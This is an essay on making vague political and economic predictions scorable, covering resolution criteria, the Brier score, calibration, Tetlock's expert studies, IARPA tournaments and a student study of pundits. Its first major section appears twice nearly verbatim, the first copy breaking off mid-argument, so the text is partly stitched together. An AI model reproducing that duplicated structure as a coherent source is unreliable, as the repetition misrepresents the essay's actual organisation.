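# Turning Vague Public Predictions into Forecasts That Can Be Scored

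## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

Scoring a forecast means comparing what it said would happen with what did happen. Meteorologists were arguing over how to do this before 1900. Commentary on politics, war and the economy is also full of forecasts, but few are worded so that anyone could mark them right or wrong. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the 2006 forecast for Iran by Stratfor, a commercial intelligence company. In the paper's condensed version, the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down".

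The first problem is that the event is unclear. If the two sides negotiate a settlement, Iran may have backed down, its opponents may have, or each side may have found something to call a success. A few sentences later in the same passage, which is reprinted in the study's *Reader Instructions*, Stratfor expected a deal that would let Iran enrich uranium but keep it from building a weapon. Anyone who takes "backing down" to mean giving up enrichment would therefore mark the forecast false even if the deal Stratfor expected came about.

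A forecast also needs a deadline, and "eventually" doesn't set one. Stratfor was writing about 2006, but its sentence didn't include the year, so the researchers sensibly added "in 2006" when they turned it into events for readers to assess. Without that date, a determined defender could point to the nuclear agreement Iran concluded with the United States and other powers in 2015 and claim that the forecast came true nine years later.

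Last, the forecast needs a numerical probability in place of "likely." Lehner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom in which people's interpretations of the word ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, where 0 is impossible and 1 is certain. If Stratfor meant 0.3, it thought the event would probably not happen.

### The parts of a resolvable proposition

Filling these gaps produces a resolvable proposition: a statement with a defined event, a deadline and a source of evidence, so that informed people would agree whether it came true. Adding a probability turns it into a forecast that can be scored. One possible repair of the Stratfor sentence has all four parts:

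- **Event:** Iran accepts a written agreement that limits its enrichment of uranium.
- **Deadline:** December 31, 2006.
- **Evidence source:** the published reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.
- **Probability:** 0.7.

Stratfor's analysts might well object that they meant something else, and the number is a guess at what they thought. A rewritten claim can be resolvable without being faithful to its author, and making it easier to resolve often makes it less faithful.

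A forecast needs to specify which event would make it true. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" in its guide *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*. The robotaxi firm could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those could happen months apart. The company also advises putting the deadline in the text of the question, because people copy questions from place to place and lose whatever was attached to them.

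Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts on thousands of questions, goes further in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Writers should pick a source that will still exist when the question is decided, say what happens if it stops publishing, and settle borderline cases in advance. These written conditions are called the resolution criteria, and the eventual decision on whether the event happened is the resolution. Metaculus also recommends asking whether a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could give the question a definite answer, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies expert prediction. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does poorly on this test because governments now seldom declare war and prefer to call their invasions something else.

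The clairvoyant test checks only whether a proposition is clear. A clear proposition can still come with no indication of how sure its author was, and then it can only be counted as a hit or a miss. That treats a forecaster who was 55% sure the same as one who was 99% sure, so it poorly measures what forecasters know.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that is simple enough to work out by hand. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts:

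Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Brier's own version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

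The table also shows how a vague word can improve a score. Suppose Stratfor could decide after the fact what "likely" had meant. If Iran backed down, it could say 0.8 and score 0.04; if Iran did not, it could say 0.3 and score 0.09. Both scores are far better than 0.25, and neither requires any knowledge of Iran. This can happen without dishonesty, because Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to misremember what they meant, so that "fair chance" comes to mean a low probability when the event did not occur and a high one when it did.

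Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under earlier systems, forecasters were tempted to announce something other than what they believed, because working out what would score well was easier than working out the weather. Under his rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she rounds up to certainty, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes p and says f has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p.

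A single score shows little about a forecaster's skill, because an event given an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. A larger set of forecasts can be used to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Discrimination is how much higher the forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not.

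A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. In Brier's illustration it rained on three occasions out of ten. Somebody who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella, and would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, because they put high probabilities on most of the wet periods and low ones on most of the dry. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, later found that the Brier score equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. For the person who always says 0.3, that is 0.21 + 0 − 0. *How to measure metacognition* applies this result to people's confidence in their own judgments.

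Published political forecasts can score quite differently on discrimination and calibration. Lehner and colleagues examined fourteen documents, including declassified US intelligence estimates, and had readers convert the wording into probabilities. The average probability was 0.744 for events that happened and 0.517 for events that did not. This is some discrimination, but not much, since 0.517 is still slightly above even odds. Calibration was fairly good, with frequencies about 0.11 away from the probabilities. The researchers attribute much of the contrast to the fact that analysts mostly write about hard questions and events they think probable.

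### Why commentators stay vague

Few commentators supply the four parts unprompted, even though the arithmetic is easy. Some have respectable reasons. Writers of forecasting documents told Lehner and colleagues, with some vigor, that precision would stop them from saying what they meant. For example, "backing down" means that a government will accept less than it wanted, and a list of treaty terms would miss that. Many also think a number would imply more precision than they have. *Verbal probabilities*, a study of how people interpret probability words, reports the same preference for words over numbers among professionals from intelligence analysts to doctors.

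The worry about false precision seems to me the weaker of the two.

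## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and to score it someone must compare it with what did happen. Meteorologists were arguing over how to do this before 1900. Commentary on politics, war and the economy is also full of forecasts, but few are worded so that anyone could mark them right or wrong. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) takes an example from the 2006 forecast for Iran by Stratfor, a commercial intelligence company. In the paper's condensed version, the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down".

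The first problem is that the event is unclear. If the two sides negotiate a settlement, Iran may have backed down, its opponents may have, or everyone may be able to claim some success. A few sentences later in the passage, which the researchers reprinted in the *Reader Instructions* for their study, Stratfor expected a deal that would let Iran enrich uranium but keep it from building a weapon. Anyone who takes "backing down" to mean giving up enrichment would therefore mark the forecast false even if the outcome Stratfor expected came about.

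A forecast also needs a deadline. Stratfor wrote "eventually," which sets none. It was writing about 2006, and the researchers sensibly added "in 2006" when they turned the sentence into events for readers to assess. Without that addition, a determined defender could claim that the forecast came true nine years late, when Iran concluded a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015.

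Finally, the forecast needs a numerical probability in place of "likely." Lehner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom in which people took the word to mean probabilities from 0.3 to 0.8. If Stratfor meant 0.3, it thought the event would probably not happen.

### The parts of a resolvable proposition

Filling these gaps produces a resolvable proposition, which is a statement with a defined event, a deadline and a source of evidence, so that informed people would agree whether it came true. Adding a probability makes it a forecast that someone can score. A repaired version of the Stratfor sentence might read: "By December 31, 2006, Iran will accept a written agreement that limits its uranium enrichment, according to the published reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate (probability 0.7)." A rewritten claim can be resolvable without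 matching what its author meant. Stratfor's analysts might well object that they meant something else, and the 0.7 is a guess at their state of mind.

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasting tools, gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of an ambiguous question. The robotaxi firm could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those events could be months apart. The company also advises putting the deadline in the question's text, because people copy questions elsewhere without the accompanying information.

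Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to pick a source that will still exist when the question is due to be decided, say what happens if that source stops publishing, and settle borderline cases in advance. These written conditions are the resolution criteria, and the eventual decision on whether the event happened is the resolution. Metaculus also recommends a test that it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies expert prediction. The writer imagines putting the question to a genuine clairvoyant and considers whether that person could give a definite answer. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is likely to fail this test, because governments now seldom declare war and prefer to call their campaigns something else.

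A proposition can be clear enough to pass the clairvoyant test and still not indicate how sure its author was. Scorers can then only count hits and misses, which treats a forecaster who was 55% sure the same as one who was 99% sure.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that is simple enough to work out by hand. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average over all N forecasts:

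Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Brier's own version adds the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice as large.

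The table also shows how much a vague word can improve a score. Suppose Stratfor could decide afterward what "likely" had meant. If Iran backed down, Stratfor would say 0.8 and score 0.04; if not, Stratfor would say 0.3 and score 0.09. Both scores are far better than 0.25, and neither requires any knowledge of Iran. This can happen without dishonesty. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as having meant a low probability if the event did not occur and a high one if it did.

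Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under earlier systems, forecasters often found it easier to work out what would score well than to work out the weather, so they were tempted to announce something other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes rain has a 0.8 chance and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 1 instead, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, a forecaster who believes p and says f has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest only when f equals p.

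A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. A larger set of forecasts also makes it possible to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Discrimination is how far the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

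A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. In Brier's illustration it rained on three occasions out of ten. Somebody who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, and would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts did better, at about 0.095, because they generally gave the wet periods higher probabilities than the dry ones. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, later showed that the Brier score equals the uncertainty of the events themselves, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. For the person who always says 0.3, that is 0.21 + 0 − 0. *How to measure metacognition* applies Murphy's result to people's confidence in their own judgments.

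Published political forecasts can score quite differently on calibration and discrimination. Lehner and colleagues examined fourteen documents, two of them declassified US intelligence estimates, and had readers assign probabilities to the wording. The average was 0.744 for events that happened and 0.517 for events that did not, so the forecasts discriminated only modestly and, on average, leaned slightly toward "yes" even for events that never happened. Calibration was fairly good, with event frequencies about 0.11 away from the assigned probabilities. The researchers attributed the contrast to analysts' tendency to write mostly about hard questions and events they think probable.

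### Why commentators stay vague

The arithmetic is simple, but few commentators give an event, a date and a number unprompted. Some have good reasons. Writers of forecasting documents insisted to Lehner and colleagues that precision would stop them from saying what they meant. For example, "backing down" conveys that a government will accept less than it wanted, which a list of treaty terms would miss. Many also think a number would imply more precision than they have. *Verbal probabilities*, a study of how people interpret words for probability, reports that professionals from intelligence analysts to doctors also prefer words to numbers.

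The worry about false precision is weaker than the worry about lost meaning, which comes up whenever someone tries to rewrite a forecast. Saying 0.7 when 0.6 would have been more accurate is a small error compared with the ambiguity of "likely", which may convey anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

Vague wording also protects reputations. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) called "vague verbiage", wording such as "could" or "a distinct possibility" that fits almost any outcome, a survival skill. High-status pundits describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so they seem to take a risk without taking one. He thought this fairly rational for people with a following to keep in an unpredictable world.

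The debate over the 2015 Iran agreement produced many vague predictions. Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen, writing for the political science site Good Authority, cited Bret Stephens of the *Wall Street Journal*, who wrote that Iran would "sooner or later" and "probably" get its bomb. David Brooks thought the deal "may" raise the chance of a wider war, and Nicholas Kristof thought that rejecting it would raise the odds of an Iranian bomb, but neither said by how much. Even if war had come, that one event could not have shown whether the deal had made it more likely. Winter-Levy and Trefethen add that established columnists are already at the top of their profession, so a public score could only embarrass them.

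Audiences reward confidence. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, collected 1.6 million predictions about the 2012 baseball playoffs from Twitter and sorted them by the strength of the verb, so that "destroy" counted as confident and "beat" did not. Among professional pundits, calling every game correctly was associated with about 3.5% more followers, and consistent confidence with almost 17% more. For amateurs the figures were 7% and almost 20%, which suggests that the taste for confidence comes from the public and not just from television producers. These are statistical associations, and they may not hold for subjects like foreign policy. Smith and Wooten chose baseball because a game ends on a known date, whereas a stock-picker can always say that people did not wait long enough.

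*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident advisers lost credibility when listeners learned that their advice was inaccurate. When that feedback was unavailable or hard to get, people went back to trusting the confident adviser. Together with Smith and Wooten's result, this suggests that commentators benefit most from sounding confident while making predictions that can't be scored, because they are rewarded for their confidence and listeners don't get the feedback that would damage their credibility when they are wrong.

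The public may not care whether pundits' predictions are scored. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), a debate on expert prediction, the economist Robin Hanson repeated a reporter's account of a Washington media firm that had dropped a large project on pundits' track records, supposedly because readers were not interested. The account is secondhand, but Hanson's explanation is plausible: people read pundits more for wit, company and a side to belong to than for accuracy.

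A few writers do publish predictions with percentages. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed 25 of them that the journalist Matt Yglesias made for 2021. Yglesias gave a 70% chance that Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish official diplomatic relations that year. They did not, so he scores 0.49 on that prediction. The Metaculus forecasters, at 38%, score 0.14, though they started two months later and had seen his numbers. At least one prediction on the list was still vague. Yglesias gave an 80% chance that people would "still" be writing articles asking whether Substack, the newsletter platform, is sustainable, but he didn't say who would count the articles.

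### Asking or translating

When forecasters are less cooperative than Yglesias, researchers can either ask them precise questions or translate what they have already published into forecasts that can be scored. Asking gives clean data, and Tetlock used this method in his long study of political experts. However, it requires the experts' consent and measures only what they tell a researcher. Lehner and colleagues point out that Tetlock's project never examined the forecasts its analysts published, which were the ones available to readers and governments.

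Translating starts from those published words. Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed it for prominent commentators who resist making testable claims. Politically balanced panels of readers would infer what each commentator meant, publish their estimates and invite corrections. Lehner and colleagues' inferred probability method is similar. Translators have to make judgments that the author never made, about which sentences are predictions, what event each one describes, how probable the author thought it was and whether it happened. An author who dislikes the score can dispute any of these judgments. Asking authors for their forecasts avoids most of these disputes, and has produced most of what researchers know about the accuracy of political experts.

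## Asking experts precise questions

Tetlock spent about twenty years asking experts precise questions, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged twelve years of experience. He promised them anonymity because wary professionals would not have cooperated without it, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

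Accounts of the study's size differ. A review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) gives 82,361 forecasts, while the 2014 paper gives about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since most questions had three possible answers and the experts gave a probability for each. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500, close to the smaller figure.

### Three possible answers

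Exactly one of the three answers had to come true, so experts could not say afterward that something else had happened. The answers were usually the status quo, more of something and less of it. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, gives the example of whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. Instead of answering "probably", experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10.

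For quantities such as economic growth, Tetlock set the cut points between answers from past variation. The middle band, "status quo," usually reached half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) on either side of the latest value. Suppose growth was 2.5% last year and its standard deviation over the past decade was 1.5 points. The band then extends 0.75 points each way, from 1.75% to 3.25%. A country with erratic growth gets a wider band, so "more," meaning growth above the band, is about as surprising there as in a steady economy.

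This format also makes it easy to compare experts with strategies that need no expertise. One is to give every outcome a probability of one third, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Another is to assume the future will resemble the past. Suppose the status quo holds 45% of the time and "more" and "less" each happen 27.5% of the time. The table uses invented numbers and Brier's original scoring, which adds the squared errors for all three outcomes.

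| Forecaster | Status quo | More | Less | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Past frequencies | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.646 |
| Confident expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.680 |

The expert correctly picks the likeliest outcome and still does worse than the chimp, because she is too sure of it.

### How the experts did

Tetlock's experts were overconfident. According to the same review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 27% of the events they called certain did not. On average, the experts did barely better than random guessing. They did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins notes people rarely mention.

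More damagingly for the experts, simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat them, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. A government that wanted to know whether a country's inflation would rise could have done better by extending the recent trend than by asking the average specialist.

Tetlock has since complained that reviewers overstated his results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book showed experts had trouble beating extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, not that they were no better than dart-throwing chimps. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he also denies that he considers subject experts useless.

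According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the book was too hard on experts for a different reason. The questions were difficult and all the possible answers were plausible, which helped the chimp. If one option had been growth of a million percent, experts would have ruled it out, while the chimp would have given it a one-in-three chance. Caplan is right about the chimp, but the extrapolation rules beat the experts on the same questions.

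Style of thinking distinguished good forecasters from bad ones, but years of experience did not. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of what probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, hedgehogs did badly partly because they predicted too much change. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock writes that the media prize tenacity in argument, which tends to go with poor judgment.

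### The clairvoyance test

Precise answers are useless if the question is vague. Tetlock's team admits in the 2023 paper that some of its questions failed the clairvoyant test, because even someone who could see the future would have had to ask the researchers what they meant.

In 1988, researchers began asking experts how likely it was that various countries would "officially declare" within 5, 10 or 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. They counted a declaration only if there was evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion to back it. This condition helps with ambiguous statements, such as a 2006 television interview in which Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, seemed to include Israel in a list of nuclear powers. His office then denied that he had meant to, so without the condition, even someone who had foreseen the interview would not have known whether to count it. People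 still disputed what it meant to be a formally declared nuclear power, so the researchers rescored the forecasts under other interpretations to see whether the results changed.

### The intelligence tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments in which five research teams competed for the best Brier score. The intelligence community chose the questions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues) lists them with their opening and closing dates. A typical early question was "Will Italy restructure or default on its debt by 31 December 2011?"

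The questions were much narrower than most commentary. Those about leaders covered every way of leaving office, so scoring them didn't require deciding whether Silvio Berlusconi had resigned or been forced out. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions had time horizons of between a month and a year, and the organizers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, since a question that everybody would answer at 99% reveals little about who is good at forecasting.

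Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the average of a control group by 60%. Moore and colleagues found that the project's forecasters were only slightly overconfident, about as much as weather forecasters. This looks like a reversal of the 2005 results, but the studies differed in too many ways to say why. The tournament forecasters competed on accuracy, many had training or worked in teams, and most of their questions came due within a year.

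People can misread even a clear question. Tetlock described one about whether French or Swiss investigators would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters took it to be about whether Israel had killed him. They were sure it had not, so they gave a low probability. The better forecasters saw that polonium could have got there in several ways, and the investigators did find it.

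### Question 1007

Question 1007, which opened on September 1, 2011, was whether a "lethal confrontation involving government forces" would occur in the South China Sea or the East China Sea by the end of the year. China and its neighbors dispute islands in both seas, so the organizers were presumably interested in the risk of a clash between states. The question closed on December 11, almost three weeks early, which suggests it had resolved as yes.

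The published list does not name the event, but one fits. According to Wikipedia's *2011 Incheon fishing incident*, South Korean coast guards were seizing a 66-ton Chinese boat for illegal fishing when a second Chinese vessel rammed their ship. The captain of the first boat stabbed two of the coast guards, and one died. This happened on the morning of December 12 in Korea, when it was still December 11 in Washington. The list also puts North Korea's nuclear test of February 12, 2013, one day earlier, under February 11.

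If this was the event, it met most of the wording. A man had died, and a coast guard is a government force. But he died during a poaching arrest, not a fight over an island. The stabbing also happened in the Yellow Sea, about 120 miles west of Incheon. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, notes that the International Hydrographic Organization puts the sea's southern limit at 33°17′ north. The stabbing was more than 250 miles north of that line, so a strict judge would have left the question open. Journalists were loose about the geography too, and a report from that week on the site of The World treated the stabbing as trouble in the South China Sea.

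A forecaster who thought a naval clash unlikely and said 5% would have scored about 0.90, on the scale from 0 to 1, instead of 0.0025. Arguably she deserved the worse score, because the question covered any lethal confrontation and fights over fishing are common. But then the tournament rewarded her rivals for reading the question literally, and an intelligence agency would have learned little about the risk of war from their forecasts.

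The organizers seem to have noticed the problem. On January 23, 2012, they opened question 1065, which covered the same two seas but required a "significant* lethal confrontation", with the asterisk apparently pointing to a definition. They made a similar change later that year. A question on whether a foreign force would "fire on, invade, or enter Syria" closed on October 3, the day Turkey shelled Syrian positions after a mortar bomb killed five people in a Turkish border town. Six days later, the organizers opened a question on whether a "significant*" Turkish force would invade or enter Syria.

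Later question writers have included fuller definitions in their questions. For a question about the United States and China, Good Judgment Open's *Fareed Zakaria GPS asks* (2017) defined a lethal confrontation as one that killed a member of either side's military, militia or law enforcement. The organizers still had to clarify, after the question opened, whether Taiwan counted. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question about Chinese forces firing on others excludes water cannon, rubber bullets, ramming and warning shots, and uses the hydrographers' boundaries for the South China Sea.

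### What the questions leave out

Tetlock acknowledges that he can't score some of the questions people argue about. In the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*, he lists disputes such as whether Truman was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan and whether Reagan's missile defense plan hastened the end of the Cold War. No later event will settle these disputes, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise and on how people weigh moral concerns. Tetlock concedes that any assessment of political judgment will always be controversial. He settles for checking whether experts' beliefs match events, whether those beliefs are consistent, and whether experts revise them when the evidence changes.

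He also expected losers to complain that standardized questions missed the subtleties of particular cases, and they did. He counted on large numbers of questions to cancel out such quirks. Asking more questions reduces the effect of random flaws, but it would not correct a consistent bias toward whatever is easy to count, such as election results, exchange rates and growth figures.

The wait for an answer further limits which questions are practical. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe tournament seasons of about nine months with more than a hundred questions, the scale needed to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Tetlock asked some experts in 1988 and 1997 to forecast changes in borders and nuclear status up to 25 years ahead, and he could not finish scoring the answers until 2022. He chose these subjects to avoid questions that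 were hopeless, such as who would be president in 25 years, or trivial, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, though the samples were small and the team makes only modest claims about the result. In his 2015 class, Tetlock said tournaments were still in their infancy and called them a glass "one-third full or two-thirds empty". One of his remedies is to ask a cluster of small questions that bear on a large one.

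Asking for a number doesn't guarantee a considered probability, either. The 2023 paper warns that people may instead report a general sense of how dangerous a situation is. If nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but someone who carries the yearly figure forward will say 1%. Answers also depend on how a researcher divides up a question. When Tetlock asked whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the same outcomes into detailed scenarios, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. Asking for a number directly saves researchers from guessing what the author of a published forecast had in mind, but the question itself may produce the number they get.

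The biggest drawback of this method, which Lehner and colleagues pointed out, is that it doesn't test what experts publish. Collins suspects that many of the experts answered off the top of their heads, since they were filling in a survey with little at stake. A columnist who writes with great confidence may have been much more careful on Tetlock's form, or less careful. The tournaments are even further from published commentary, because the forecasters were volunteers. Tetlock told his class that software engineers were overrepresented among the best of them and political scientists were scarce. He also promised his original experts anonymity, so readers can't look up a particular columnist in his results to decide whether to trust them.

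## Deciding which statements count as predictions

Checking whether a particular columnist is worth trusting has to start with the columns. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College in New York collected predictions that American political commentators had made of their own accord, and published the results under each commentator's name.

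Nobody had asked these people precise questions, so the students had to decide which of the statements these people made were predictions. That choice can change a person's hit rate a good deal, because including or excluding a statement changes the number of predictions counted and often the number of hits.

### Choosing what to read

Someone other than the forecaster should choose which predictions to count. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the records of well-known futurists, found that almost all of them made a great many predictions and then counted only the successes. A forecaster who gets 20 predictions right out of 500 has a hit rate of 4%, but can look accurate by listing only those 20.

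The Hamilton students took a sample instead. They listed 22 newspaper columnists: the ten most widely read liberals, the ten most widely read conservatives and the top two independents. They added the 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the Sunday-morning interview programs *Meet the Press*, *This Week* and *Face the Nation*. Two people were on both lists, which left 56 names. The study period ran from September 2007 to December 2008, which included the primaries and the presidential election between Barack Obama and John McCain.

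Each student then drew five names at random. For a columnist, the student read 20 columns, also picked at random. For a television guest, the student read the transcript of every appearance, or a random 20 if there were more. If someone had made fewer than five testable predictions, the student drew another name. The group later added George Will of the *Washington Post* because he was so prominent, which brought the total to 26.

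The students reported 472 predictions in total, but the tallies for the 26 people add up to 436. Part of the gap may be an error, since the paper lists 29 predictions for David Brooks of the *New York Times* in the text but 19 in the box beside it.

Replacing people removed from the sample those who made the fewest testable predictions, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Readers therefore can't tell how often a famous commentator writes 20 columns with fewer than five testable predictions, which would have been one of the more useful findings.

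### How few predictions there were

To find predictions, the students compiled a dictionary of predictive words and rated each from 1 (the event can't happen) to 5 (it will), with 3 for a hedge. They first included "would" but removed it because commentators mostly used it for hypotheticals, such as whom Hillary Clinton would have picked as her running mate if she had won the primaries.

Two students coded each person's statements separately, then compared lists, agreed on a final one and threw out whatever they judged untestable. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before they talked, so it's hard to say how much the final list depended on the written rule and how much on negotiation. Still, two coders are better than one. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* reports that Steve LeCompte, the founder of CXO Advisory, gathered the firm's collection of more than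 6,500 stock market forecasts alone.

The columns contained few testable predictions. There were six in twenty of Kathleen Parker's columns, six in Clarence Page's sample, nine in Bob Herbert's, ten in Thomas Friedman's and eleven in Eugene Robinson's. With six predictions, changing the verdict on one moves the hit rate by 17 percentage points.

The students expected to find even fewer testable predictions on television than in columns, so they read nearly all the transcripts. But Hank Paulson, the Treasury secretary, made 22 testable predictions in six appearances, and Howard Wolfson, the Clinton campaign's communications director, made 18 in six. This is probably because interviewers ask guests what will happen, while columnists can write about something else.

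### Conditional claims

Herbert liked to discuss several possible futures at once. During the primaries he predicted what both a President Clinton and a President Obama would do, though only one could take office. The students rated how far the "if" part of each conditional claim had come true, and dropped the claim if it had not.

The students were right to drop conditional predictions whose "if" part turned out false, but their reason was mistaken. They argued that the rest of such a prediction is "by default inaccurate as well". When someone says that a game will be called off if it rains, and it stays dry, her prediction has not been tested, so it should not be counted as wrong. Leaving such predictions out can change a score. Herbert got four of his nine counted predictions right, or 44%. If he had also made three predictions about a Clinton presidency, and the students had counted those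 as misses, he would have scored four out of twelve, or 33%.

Some conditions are too loose for anyone to tell whether they were met. The usual example is "if current trends continue." A coder should treat a claim with this condition as vague, because the forecaster can always say that the trends did not continue. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026), which rates stock market commentators, has a stricter rule, excluding any forecast whose condition depends on something other than stock returns. This saves the grader from investigating interest rates or wars, but it loses some testable forecasts.

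### Repeated claims

Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of McCain's, made 41 predictions and got 27 wrong. He repeatedly predicted, in different words, that McCain would win particular swing states and the presidency. The students coded repeated predictions separately but evidently still counted them in the totals. If 20 of Graham's misses were versions of the single claim that McCain would win, counting that claim once would cut his total from 41 to 22 and raise his hit rate from 32% to 59%. That would move him from one of the worst forecasters in the study to a respectable one.

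Merging repeated predictions can also be unfair. Sam Donaldson of ABC said in September 2007 that Clinton would be the Democratic nominee. Repeating that the following May would have been a much worse forecast, because Obama was ahead by then. A coder who keeps only the first statement excuses the forecaster for ignoring later events, and one who keeps only the last gives credit to a forecaster who switched to the right answer late. It seems better to keep every statement but give each event the same total weight, so that twenty predictions of a McCain victory together count as much as one prediction.

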